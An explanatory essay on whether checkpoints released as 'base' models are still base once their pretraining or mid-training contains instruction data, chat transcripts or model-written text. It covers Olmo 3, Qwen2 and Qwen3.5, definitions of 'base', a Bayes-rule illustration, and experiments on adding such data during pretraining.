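# Are Base Models Pretrained on Instruction Data Still Base Models?

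## What is a base model, and how does instruction data reach it?

A base model is a language model that has been trained to continue text from a very large body of documents but not yet turned into an assistant. Today's chatbots all started out as base models. Developers often publish the base model alongside the chat version, and researchers treat it as evidence of what the model could do, and how it behaved, before anyone trained it to answer requests. That evidence is less clear now, because many checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) that developers now release as "base" have already been trained on questions paired with answers, chat transcripts, or text written by other models. Some of them answer questions much as an assistant would, without further training.

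### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm runs the model over real documents and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the tokens that really did come next get a higher probability. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to x_T, training drives down a quantity called the loss:

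L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to each token based on the tokens before it. The loss does not measure whether the text is true or helpful. The model writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

This makes for odd replies to a plain request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes some of the faults of GPT-3, an early base model, to its being trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants. In OpenAI's published example, GPT-3 was given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" and continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible prediction, since the prompt could well come from a list of exercises. A forum page with a username, a date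 and a joke about the question would also have been a plausible continuation. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, began its answer with "People went to the moon".

Even ending a prompt with "Answer:" does not guarantee that a base model will attempt the right answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that good textbooks deliberately print wrong answers to explain the mistake, and that a base model may reproduce this pattern. They found such passages in a real pretraining corpus, including one on a common error in supply-and-demand analysis.

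People usually get useful work out of a base model by few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before an unsolved one, so that the likeliest continuation is another solution. The examples can also be conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early assistant that consisted of a base model and a prompt with fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. The model was still only predicting text, but after fourteen such conversations, the likely next text was another helpful reply. Few-shot prompting has limits, however. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time.

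### From web text to assistant

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the training pipeline because its developers published the data and checkpoints from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage as pretraining on web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material. The larger version, with 32 billion parameters, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days, using up to 1,024 GPUs.

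The next stage was mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, selected mixture. For Olmo 3, this mixture was 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and training on it took about a day and a half. A further stage trained the model on long documents so that it could handle more text at once. The developers released the model as Olmo 3 Base only after these stages, so mid-training is part of producing the base model.

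Mid-training usually coincides with annealing, which means lowering the learning rate towards zero. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes a common schedule in which the rate warms up, stays high and constant for most of the run, and then decays. Developers often introduce their best data during the fast part of the decay. This timing is common practice but has not been proven optimal. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) cites Qwen3, whose developers changed the data and sped up the decay in the same stage, and notes that the practice does not establish that the two belong together.

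Data seen late in training may affect a model more than data seen earlier. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated their search for leaked test questions on the late stages, citing earlier findings that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. A late mixture with under 2% of the tokens could therefore have a disproportionate effect on the finished base model. Researchers who want to examine the model without that influence look for a pre-anneal checkpoint, a copy the developer saved before annealing began.

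All training after the base model is called post-training, and it normally starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests, pairs each with a good response, and trains the model on the pairs. Each pair is written in a chat template, a fixed format for conversations. One marker precedes the user's request, another precedes the assistant's response, and a third marks the end of the text. The markers are usually special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that the developer reserves for this purpose. Chan and colleagues argue that the markers act as a signal of success, because the text after the assistant's marker is always a successful response in training and the model learns to produce one there. They add that nobody expects the markers to have appeared in the pretraining data, but that claim can be wrong.

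The other detail is loss masking. Fine-tuning uses the same prediction objective as pretraining, but with a switch mₜ in front of each term:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

In fine-tuning, the switch mₜ is 1 for response tokens and 0 for request tokens, so the model learns to write answers but not questions. In ordinary pretraining, mₜ is 1 for every token. The settings for OLMo 2 1B in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follow this division, restricting the loss to assistant tokens in fine-tuning but not in mid-training. A question-answer pair in mid-training therefore also teaches the model to produce the user's side, which the same pair in fine-tuning does not.

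The next stage is preference training. Each request in the data now has two responses, one preferred and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues instead had people rank the model's outputs, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

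In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from such a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the result. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one question and rates each against the rest. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the formula, where rᵢ is the reward of answer i:

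Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more probable and answers with a negative Aᵢ less probable. If all the answers in the group are wrong, they all get the same reward, so every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore depends on a starting model that already gets some answers right. This is one reason the pretraining data matters, especially since developers sometimes skip fine-tuning and start reinforcement learning from the base model, as Guo and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

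### How assistant-like text gets into pretraining

Pretraining data has always included some questions with answers, because people write forum threads, exam keys and help pages. More recently, it has also included text in the form of a chat model's replies, often in the same style. Developers add this text deliberately, create it by having models rewrite documents, or collect it unknowingly when they scrape the web.

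The clearest case of deliberate addition is Qwen2, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write that, as with earlier Qwen models, they integrated "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining to improve instruction-following and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). Instruction data here means text made of a request and a response that fulfils it. The same report defines its base models as "pre-trained but unaligned to human preferences", which is consistent with this practice because training on instructions is not the same as training on preferences. But anyone who downloads Qwen2-72B expecting a base model with no training in following instructions is mistaken. It is hard to tell how mistaken, because Yang and colleagues do not say how much of their 7 trillion tokens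 was instruction data, what format it took, or when in training it was used.

Olmo 3's mid-training mixture, for example, includes 1.1 billion tokens from the fine-tuning set of an earlier assistant, Tülu 3, and 5 billion from Flan, a collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ettinger and colleagues tested the Tülu data with and without the chat template. When the data contained the template's special tokens, the trained model kept producing them, so the scoring software could no longer find its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The score was 46.02 when the same template was written in ordinary text. The developers removed the template and put blank lines between the messages. Olmo 3 Base therefore trained on assistant conversations without learning the format its chat version uses, so a base model's difficulty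 with a chat template is weak evidence that it has seen no chats.

Instruction data can also enter less conspicuously through rewriting, in which a developer has a language model rephrase web documents, usually to get cleaner or denser training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested two kinds of prompt, one for rewriting a document as clear prose in the style of Wikipedia and one for presenting the same information as a conversation of questions and answers. The rewriting model is often already an assistant, as it was for FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). One of the prompts tested in that paper has the model turn a document into a table and then add a question and answer about it.

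For the released model Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI chat model, to turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct to write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. The Reddit set added 101 million items to mid-training, averaging fewer than 60 tokens each. Together, the question-answer sets, instruction data and worked reasoning traces make up roughly 28% of the mid-training mixture, but only about half a percent of all the tokens in the base model's training. When an assistant model rewrites a page, the facts may still come from a person, but the wording comes from the assistant, and in the question-answer versions so does the pattern of request and response. Pages rewritten as plain prose carry over only the assistant's wording, so they presumably pull a model less strongly towards answering questions.

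Instruction data can reach a base model through web scraping without the developer deciding to include it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have posted its answers online, and later web crawls collect them. Guo and colleagues report this for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 reasoner. They write that they used only ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data on purpose, even during annealing. Yet some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and they concede that the base model may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. They do not count the answers, so their report shows that instruction data can arrive this way but reveals little about how much does.

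In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers draw on, and corrected for errors in the software that detects AI text. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Such text appears on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, compared with 11.6% on the most central ones.

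Those figures overstate the problem for base models in one respect. The 24% includes text such as a shop description that someone polished with a chatbot, which may look nothing like an answer to a request. Developers also filter what they crawl, so the share in a training set can differ considerably from the share on the web. But because of the trend, a developer who adds no instruction data, and so produces what one may call a clean base model, can no longer promise that its training data is free of chatbot text unless the crawl is old.

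### What researchers use base models for

What counts as a base model matters because people use base models not only as raw material for assistants but also as evidence, in three ways.

Developers compare base models to judge pretraining. Yang and colleagues, for instance, report that Qwen2-72B scores 84.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, "as a base language model", and compare it with other developers' models. Such comparisons are meant to show which developer's data and methods helped the model learn more, but practice with the test's format could distort the results.

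Base models are also the baseline for measuring what post-training adds. OpenAI said that its InstructGPT training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Researchers can test such a claim by comparing the model before and after post-training, but the result depends on how much of the unlocking had already happened during pretraining.

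Finally, researchers study base models to learn what a model is like before it becomes an assistant. Chan and colleagues list five studies that trace the internal pathways behind a model's reasoning, all using only base models. Marks and colleagues hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Testing that account requires a model whose training has not yet favored the Assistant.

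## What can "base" mean once pretraining data is curated?

Whether a checkpoint is evidence of what came before the assistant depends on what its developer meant by "base". The word can mean that the developer hasn't yet run anything it calls post-training, that the model learned only by next-token prediction with every token counting towards the loss, that nobody deliberately put instruction data into the training, or that the model continues a text where an assistant would answer. These meanings were roughly equivalent for GPT-3, so nobody had to choose between them, but recent checkpoints often fit some of these meanings but not others.

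### Four criteria and where they disagree

Base models are usually defined by training stage. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, reserve the name for models that are "pre-trained only, without any post-training". This definition is easy to apply because developers label their training stages, but developers also decide where each stage ends. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus that includes synthetic "SFT-style" (supervised fine-tuning) text in categories called sft-code, sft-stem and sft-general. A checkpoint from the end of that pretraining run is a base model under this definition, even though NVIDIA named part of the data after a post-training method.

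Mid-training makes it harder to say which models are base models. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and adopts a working one: any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* calls the concept "theoretically nebulous" and describes the phase as a warm-up for post-training. If mid-training is a separate phase, Olmo 3 Base is not strictly a pretrained-only model. Two developers could train on the same documents in the same order, and one could call the result a "base model" while the other calls it a fine-tuned model because they labeled the last phase differently.

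Even a model trained only on instructions can count as a base model by the stage criterion. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned real user queries into about 18 million templates, matched them to pretraining documents, and used a small model to fill in each template and extract an answer from the document. It then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on the resulting instruction-answer pairs alone. No post-training followed, so these are base models by stage, but hardly by any other standard. The paper describes the training as using the "instruction-tuning objective", and the models answer at such length by default that they give short answers a low probability. The paper also concedes that ordinary pretraining probably produces a better predictor of ordinary documents, which was the original purpose of base models.

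Conversely, a post-trained model can be made to behave like a base model. VentureBeat reported that a researcher, Jack Morris, turned gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already post-trained, back into a model that continues text freely. Morris claimed to have recovered only the base model's probability distribution, "with some error", and not its original weights. The result is still not a base model if the term is defined by training stage.

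One could define "base" by the learning objective instead. In the talk *The Base Model is Dead* (2026), Varun Singh, pretraining lead at Arcee AI (which calls one of its own releases a "true base model"), argues that stage names have become less informative now that conversations can appear at any stage. Singh prefers to distinguish next-token prediction on supplied text from reinforcement learning. The two differ mathematically, but the distinction does not work well as a definition of "base", because supervised fine-tuning is also next-token prediction on supplied text, so a chat model made by fine-tuning alone would count as base.

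A stricter criterion would require every token to count towards the loss, which excludes fine-tuning that masks the user's request. But masking seems a poor test of whether a model is base. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which instruction tuning worked better when the model also learned to predict the instructions. A developer could therefore drop the mask, meet the stricter criterion and still produce an assistant.

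Researchers who need an uncontaminated baseline usually look at the pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues studied how little training it takes to make a model follow instructions, and their results would have been less surprising if the models had already been trained on instruction data. They had no guarantee that Llama-2-7B hadn't been, so they repeated their experiments on the weaker OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose pretraining did not "intentionally" include instruction-tuning data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) is concerned with model-generated text instead, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively "clean" because newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may have trained on other models' output.

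The first of these tests concerns what the developer intended, and the second concerns who wrote the text. A recent web crawl can pass on intent and fail on authorship, since it may contain chatbot answers that nobody chose to include. The pairs in *FineInstructions* are close to the reverse. At least 80% of each answer is an excerpt from the source document, so much of the wording may be human, but the arrangement into request and response is deliberate. The data criterion is still the most useful of the four for someone choosing a baseline, if they say which version they mean and the developer has disclosed enough to check it.

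Anyone can observe a model's behaviour by prompting it, without any disclosure from its developer. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows an example from Ministral-3-8B-Base, a model from the French company Mistral. Given the prompt "List three causes of World War I," the model continued with what looked like a page from a homework-help site, including user names, ID numbers and posting times. This result depended on querying the model directly, without a chat template, because chat interfaces suppress this kind of output.

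There is also no sharp line between continuing and answering. Hewitt and colleagues write that responses lie on a spectrum with "no single boundary", and they measure a model by how often a judge model prefers its responses to those of an instruction-tuned counterpart. Plain Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of these comparisons. Combining it with three hand-written rules raised the win rate to 24.4% without changing the model's weights. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the text, penalize repetition, and shift the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts.

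The rules contain no information about recipes or history, so the ability to match a response to a request must already have been in the model. Another of their tests supports this. It measured how often a model gives an instruction's real response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. The base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B-Feb2024, the figures were 74.5% before instruction tuning and 74.3% after. A base model that doesn't answer instructions may thus be quite close to doing so, and a modest amount of instruction data could plausibly be enough to make it answer.

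### The case of Qwen3.5-9B-Base

Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a 2026 checkpoint from Alibaba's Qwen team, is hard to classify under any of these criteria. On its model card, the documentation page published with a model, Qwen calls it the "pre-trained only model" and recommends it for fine-tuning and research, "not direct interaction". But the same card lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". That line may be left over from the chat version's card, but Qwen doesn't explain it on the page.

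The card also states that the control tokens, which mark turns in the chat template, "were trained". Qwen uses the same wording for the smaller Qwen3.5-2B-Base, so it is not an error on a single page.

The stated reason for training the control tokens during pretraining is to let users fine-tune the model without training its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. If a control token never occurs in training, its input embedding stays near its random starting value, and anyone who later fine-tunes the model on chats has to train it. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. Training the embeddings as well would lose much of that saving, because Qwen3.5-9B-Base has 248,320 vocabulary entries with 4,096 numbers each, or about a billion parameters in all.

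But an input embedding learns only from text that contains its token. The most obvious source of turn markers is conversations in the chat template, and if Qwen used those, the checkpoint has been trained on the format its assistant version uses. This is an inference, since developers could in principle place the markers around ordinary documents. By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues did not introduce such tokens in Olmo 3 until supervised fine-tuning.

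One user noticed the contradiction and asked about it on the Qwen checkpoint's discussion page. The user planned to build a full post-training process on the model and wanted to start as close as possible to a clean base. They asked about supervised fine-tuning, chat tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning, safety alignment, and training in reasoning or tool use. They also asked about template training "beyond tokenizer/control-token support" and mid-training on instruction, chat or reasoning data. The user accepted that further training on raw code, papers or web text still counts as pretraining, and wanted only a yes or no on whether the checkpoint was suitable, without proprietary details. As of 28 July 2026, the thread had no reply.

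The last item on the user's list is the important one, because Qwen could truthfully say that it had run no post-training and still have put many conversations into mid-training. In another thread about the Qwen checkpoint, a commenter asserted that the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 base models were mid-trained on "assistant-aligned data", but cited no evidence. The claim is plausible because Qwen has said that Qwen2's pretraining included instruction data, but this doesn't confirm it. For now, nobody outside the company can tell whether Qwen3.5-9B-Base meets the data criterion.

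### Plausible continuations and correct answers

Chan and colleagues think that the distinction between base and chat models still holds despite these difficulties. They argue that a base model learns to produce plausible text, meaning only the statistically most likely continuation, whereas tests of reasoning score whether the answer is correct. They compare giving a base model such tests to testing a tumour classifier on whether it can tell a patient's gender. If it did this worse for older patients, that would not show that such classifiers are biased about gender, because nobody trained this one to predict gender.

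A base model's wrong answer is weak evidence of bad reasoning, because the model may not have been answering the question. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound. They conclude that researchers cannot assume findings about reasoning in base models carry over to assistants.

Chan and colleagues tested base models on prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where it follows that Sam made dinner. If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, nothing follows about whether Ann had lunch. But a model can complete both prompts by following a simple text pattern. It finds the name that has appeared only once, then copies the words that came after it. Earlier interpretability research had found mechanisms for both steps inside language models. The researchers wrote 7,600 prompts of each kind and ran them on 13 base models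 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models followed the pattern on most prompts, whether or not the conclusion was valid.

This fits their account but is not decisive. They ran no chat models on the same prompts, so the experiment does not show that post-training removes the habit. The prompts are also unfinished prose with no request in them. Some of the models came from the OLMo 2 family, whose mid-training included the Flan instruction collection, but a sentence about Ann's lunch contains little that would elicit what a model learned from Flan.

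Chan and colleagues grant that no hard boundary separates pretraining data from post-training data, since developers now mix instruction data into pretraining. But they argue that pretraining does not deliberately exclude wrong answers and fallacies, whereas developers select post-training data to contain only successful responses and mark those responses with a chat template. Pretraining therefore remains a noisy signal if the goal is correctness.

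This seems right for a plain web crawl, but it is less convincing for a mixture in which the developer has curated part of the data just as strictly. For one of Olmo 3's mid-training sets, Ettinger and colleagues generated problems that a Python program can check, and kept only the reasoning traces that reached the correct answer. Patel and colleagues had a judge model grade their pairs from 1 to 5 and discarded everything below 4. The rest of a pretraining mixture still contains mistakes. But a model predicts what follows texts that begin like the prompt, and if nearly all of those texts continue with curated responses, the plausible continuation is a correct answer.

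Chan and colleagues reason similarly about chat models. They write that these models still predict the next token, but that training has made being correct and helpful part of what is plausible. It is hard to see why the same examples should have this effect in fine-tuning but not in mid-training. The argument is stronger for preference training and reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards good responses directly and the objective is different. For a base checkpoint with instruction data, the reply depends on how strongly the prompt points to the curated part of the mixture.

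### How a small share of instruction data can decide the answer

Hypothetical numbers give a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose 1% of training documents are instruction data, and half of these open with a bare question, with no title or other text before it. Other documents usually begin with a headline, a menu or an introduction, so suppose only 1 in 10,000 of them opens with a bare question.

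Out of a million documents, 10,000 are instruction data, and 5,000 of these open with a bare question. Of the other 990,000 documents, 99 do. When the prompt is a bare question, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it comes from an instruction document (I) and not from any other document (W):

P(I | question) = P(question | I) P(I) / [P(question | I) P(I) + P(question | W) P(W)]

= (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.98

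A model that had learned this mixture perfectly would answer about 98% of the time because of the instruction data alone, even though that data made up only 1% of its training documents. If 99% of the answers in the instruction data are right, and 60% of the continuations elsewhere are, the model would answer about 98% of bare questions correctly, compared with 60% without the instruction data. The textbook passages with deliberate mistakes are still in the training set, but they have almost no influence on this prompt.

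Now put a forum header in front of the same question, with a username and a date. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ordinary documents begins like this, and only 1 in a million instruction documents. The calculation becomes:

P(I | header and question) = (0.000001 × 0.01) / (0.000001 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00001

The probability has fallen from 98% to about 1 in 100,000. The same weights should now continue with a forum thread, in which the next post may be a good answer, a joke or a complaint that someone asked the same question last week. Sebastian Raschka likewise notes that the sources in pretraining share no single policy for how to respond, and that the model continues whichever format the beginning of the text suggests.

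A share of 1% is realistic. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists 454 billion tokens of "General SFT" (1.97%) and 351 billion of "Code-SFT" (1.52%) in a first training phase of 23 trillion tokens. Those are shares of tokens, but the example counts documents, and the share of documents can be much larger when the items are short. The multiple-choice questions that Ettinger and colleagues made from Reddit posts are 5.9% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture but about 43% of its documents, and each one is a separate example of how a document can begin.

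The result is more sensitive to the other assumptions. If 1 in 100 ordinary documents opened with a bare question, the 98% would drop to 34%. At the original rates, an instruction document becomes the more likely source of a bare question once instruction data makes up only about 1 in 5,000 documents. Chatbot answers posted online might reach that level without any decision by the developer, and a clean base model could then also answer bare questions fairly often.

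Real models also learn a mixture imperfectly, and the order of the data matters. Instruction and question-answer data made up a far larger share of Olmo 3's mid-training than of its training as a whole, and it is unclear which share better reflects the model's predictions when training ends.

The chat template is the extreme case. If its special tokens occur only in conversations, the probability that a prompt containing them comes from a conversation is 1, however small the share of conversations in the training data. It therefore matters how Qwen trained its control tokens. If it trained them on conversations, a user who queries Qwen3.5-9B-Base through the template is prompting the model to continue a conversation, where an assistant always replies.

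So "base" may be a matter of degree, and the degree varies with the prompt. Stage, objective and data describe how a developer made a checkpoint and stay the same across prompts, but the checkpoint's behaviour changes. The rate at which it answers questions therefore means little unless it is reported with the prompts used.

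## What do developers gain by putting instruction data into pretraining?

Developers will use instruction data in post-training anyway, so the question is whether using some of it in pretraining helps. A fair test would train two models on the same number of tokens, one with instruction data and one without, put both through the same post-training, and compare them on tasks unlike the added data. No published experiment fully meets all of these conditions. Together, the experiments support adding instruction data to pretraining most clearly for mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

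### Adding instruction data as the learning rate falls

In *MiniCPM*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) made an early case for adding fine-tuning data while the learning rate decays. The loss falls fastest in this phase, so they expected good data to have the most effect then. They also worried that spreading a small dataset over a long run would mean repeating it too often.

One experiment used two copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model checkpoint saved before learning-rate decay. One copy went through the decay on ordinary pretraining data, and the other on a mixture that also contained fine-tuning data and high-quality unlabelled text. Both were then fine-tuned on the same 4 billion tokens. The copy trained on the mixture scored 50.9 on MMLU, against 44.6 for the control, and 42.3 on GSM8K, against 27.7.

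That copy had also been trained on more fine-tuning data in total, which could explain the gap. Hu and colleagues checked this with a 1.2-billion-parameter model by doubling the control's fine-tuning from 6 to 12 billion tokens. Its MMLU score stayed at 47.9, and its score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, rose only from 40.9 to 41.2. With the richer decay mixture and 6 billion tokens of fine-tuning, the model reached 49.6 on MMLU and 49.1 on C-Eval, but it scored lower than the control on GSM8K, at 31.8 against 34.4.

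Most of the benefit therefore remained after the same post-training, but some of it may have come from the unlabelled text. The added data also included school textbooks and questions, which probably helped on the exams.

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili tested the effect of instruction data by training two copies of a 1.9-billion-parameter checkpoint through 50,000 steps of learning-rate decay. Both copies got extra books, papers and encyclopedias, and their mixtures differed only in that one contained 7% instruction data. The copy trained on that mixture scored 51.21 on MMLU, against 43.75 for the other, and 28.89 on GSM8K, against 12.81.

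A small share of instruction data can substantially raise a base model's scores on its own. But Li and colleagues did not post-train both copies, so fine-tuning might have closed much of the gap between them. Most of their tests also used a question-and-answer format, like the added data, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that format.

### Turning web pages into questions and answers

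Using instruction data throughout pretraining requires much more of it, so developers generate it. For *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024), Cheng, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write about five question-answer pairs for a given text. They ran it on 40 million of their 200 million web texts and appended the pairs to each text. The control models trained on the same number of tokens of plain web text. Adding the pairs raised the average score across nine benchmarks from 45.1 to 46.6 for a model with 500 million parameters and from 48.6 to 49.7 for one with 1.3 billion.

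A second control mixed the web text with the tasks that Cheng and colleagues had used to train the question writer. The smaller model trained on this mix averaged 44.4, so those tasks alone do not explain the improvement.

Cheng and colleagues then gave the 500-million-parameter models the same instruction tuning. Both had started at about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options. The model that had seen question-answer pairs soon pulled ahead and kept improving. The model that wrote the questions had not been trained on any of the nine benchmarks, but it had been trained on similar academic tasks, such as reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning.

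Patel and colleagues found larger gains when they trained models on instruction pairs alone. In a comparison using the web corpus that Cheng and colleagues had released, their model scored 31.7% on MixEval, a selection of academic questions on which scores track human judgments of answer quality. Models trained on the same number of tokens scored 17.8% with the raw text and 19.8% with Cheng and colleagues' version.

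The comparison with raw text is uneven, because one model was trained entirely on answering requests and the other not at all. Neither had any post-training, and a little fine-tuning might have helped the raw-text model a lot, since Hewitt and colleagues found that base models can already be close to following instructions. Other question-answer datasets make a fairer comparison. On a larger corpus of 300 billion tokens, the best of these scored 27.1%, against 33.0% for Patel and colleagues' data, which suggests that the variety and quality of the pairs matter too.

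### Can fine-tuning catch up?

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) followed the effect through every later stage of training. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. The control used only a general corpus. The other three drew 20% of their tokens from questions with worked solutions. One used a large, varied set, another used a small set of long, high-quality solutions, and the third used both. The team then fine-tuned all four models the same way on the small set.

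| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| Small, high-quality set | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Large, varied set | 64.09 | 46.70 |
| Both sets | 64.07 | 50.95 |

The averages drop after fine-tuning because the second round of tests was harder and included competition mathematics. Adding the small set to the large one did not change the average after pretraining but raised it by about 4 points after fine-tuning. A developer who judged the mixtures by base-model scores would have missed that gain. After reinforcement learning, the model with both sets averaged 56.66, compared with 37.92 for the control.

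Akter and colleagues also doubled the control's fine-tuning data. Its average rose to 34.01, still below the weakest of the other three models, and they concluded that fine-tuning cannot make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining. The experiment does not quite establish that, because the control saw less reasoning data in total as well as seeing it later. The other models' pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, while the control's doubled fine-tuning came to roughly 100 billion tokens on the paper's figures (9.6 million samples of a little over 10,000 tokens each).

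Post-training also seems to have damaged the control. Its MMLU score fell from 61.67 after pretraining to 52.14 after fine-tuning and 41.10 after reinforcement learning, while the score of the model with both sets rose from 65.42 to 73.49 and then dipped to 72.91. The scoring method may account for some of the control's first drop, and a recipe better suited to the control might have narrowed the gap. Still, a base model that withstands heavy post-training is useful to a developer, even if it does not reason much better before it.

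The gains were largest on tests that resembled the added data. The large set was 56% mathematics, and adding it raised the average mathematics score from 47.17 to 75.56 before fine-tuning. The score on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending to a short passage, fell from 77.38 to 76.69.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* helps separate the effect of subject matter from that of format. The control continued training on web text, while other models of the same size trained for the same number of tokens on web text mixed with code, mathematics or Flan instructions. All then had the same fine-tuning. At one billion parameters, the loss on GSM8K was 0.851 with the mathematics mixture and 0.942 with Flan, the same as the control. Flan also made almost no difference on LIMA, a small set of assistant-style requests and responses.

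The mathematics mixture consisted of problems with step-by-step solutions, so it was also instruction data, but it differed from Flan in subject. These results may be consistent with the large gains from Li and colleagues' 7% if fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format quickly, whether or not the model has seen it before. The lasting advantage would then come mainly from what the examples teach about mathematics, code or science. This is only a conjecture, since the models were small and Flan made up just 5% of its mixture.

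It is also unclear how much ordinary text a late mixture needs. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), which describes a Russian reasoning model, compared two mid-training mixtures of 40 billion tokens. On most mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, the instruction-only mixture matched or beat the one that also included web pages and code. In *Midtraining Bridges*, by contrast, specialized data worked better mixed with web text than alone, and mixing also preserved more of the model's ability to predict web text. The T-pro benchmarks would not have detected a loss of that ability.

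### Why earlier training might help

One likely reason is the learning rate. Akter and colleagues used a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining, 60 times the 5 × 10⁻⁶ they used in fine-tuning. Raising the rate or repeating the data in fine-tuning is risky because a model that trains only on a small dataset soon starts to memorize it.

Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, found that pretraining tolerates far more repetition. They mixed datasets of about 300 million tokens each, in music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs, into the pretraining data of billion-parameter models. Each model trained on 200 billion tokens in total, so at a 5% share it went through its dataset about 33 times. They then fine-tuned each model on that same dataset until its loss on held-out examples stopped improving.

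In fine-tuning, that loss began to rise after about five passes. Yet the model that had already trained on the music data 33 times overfitted less than the model training on it for the first time. Baek and colleagues attribute this to the general text around the music data, which kept the model from memorizing it. Across the three subjects, early exposure lowered the final loss by 0.8% to 2.0%. But with only 3 million tokens of music data, the repetition did more harm than good in long runs.

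Earlier exposure can also reduce forgetting, since a model that starts fine-tuning closer to its target has less to change. *Midtraining Bridges* gives a bound for this. Let J_P be the loss on pretraining text, J_T the loss on fine-tuning data, and θ₀ and θ_K the parameters before and after K steps of fine-tuning at learning rate η. Then, if both losses are smooth and η is small enough:

J_P(θ_K) − J_P(θ₀) ≤ −η Σₖ ⟨∇J_P(θₖ), ∇J_T(θₖ)⟩ + Lη (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*)

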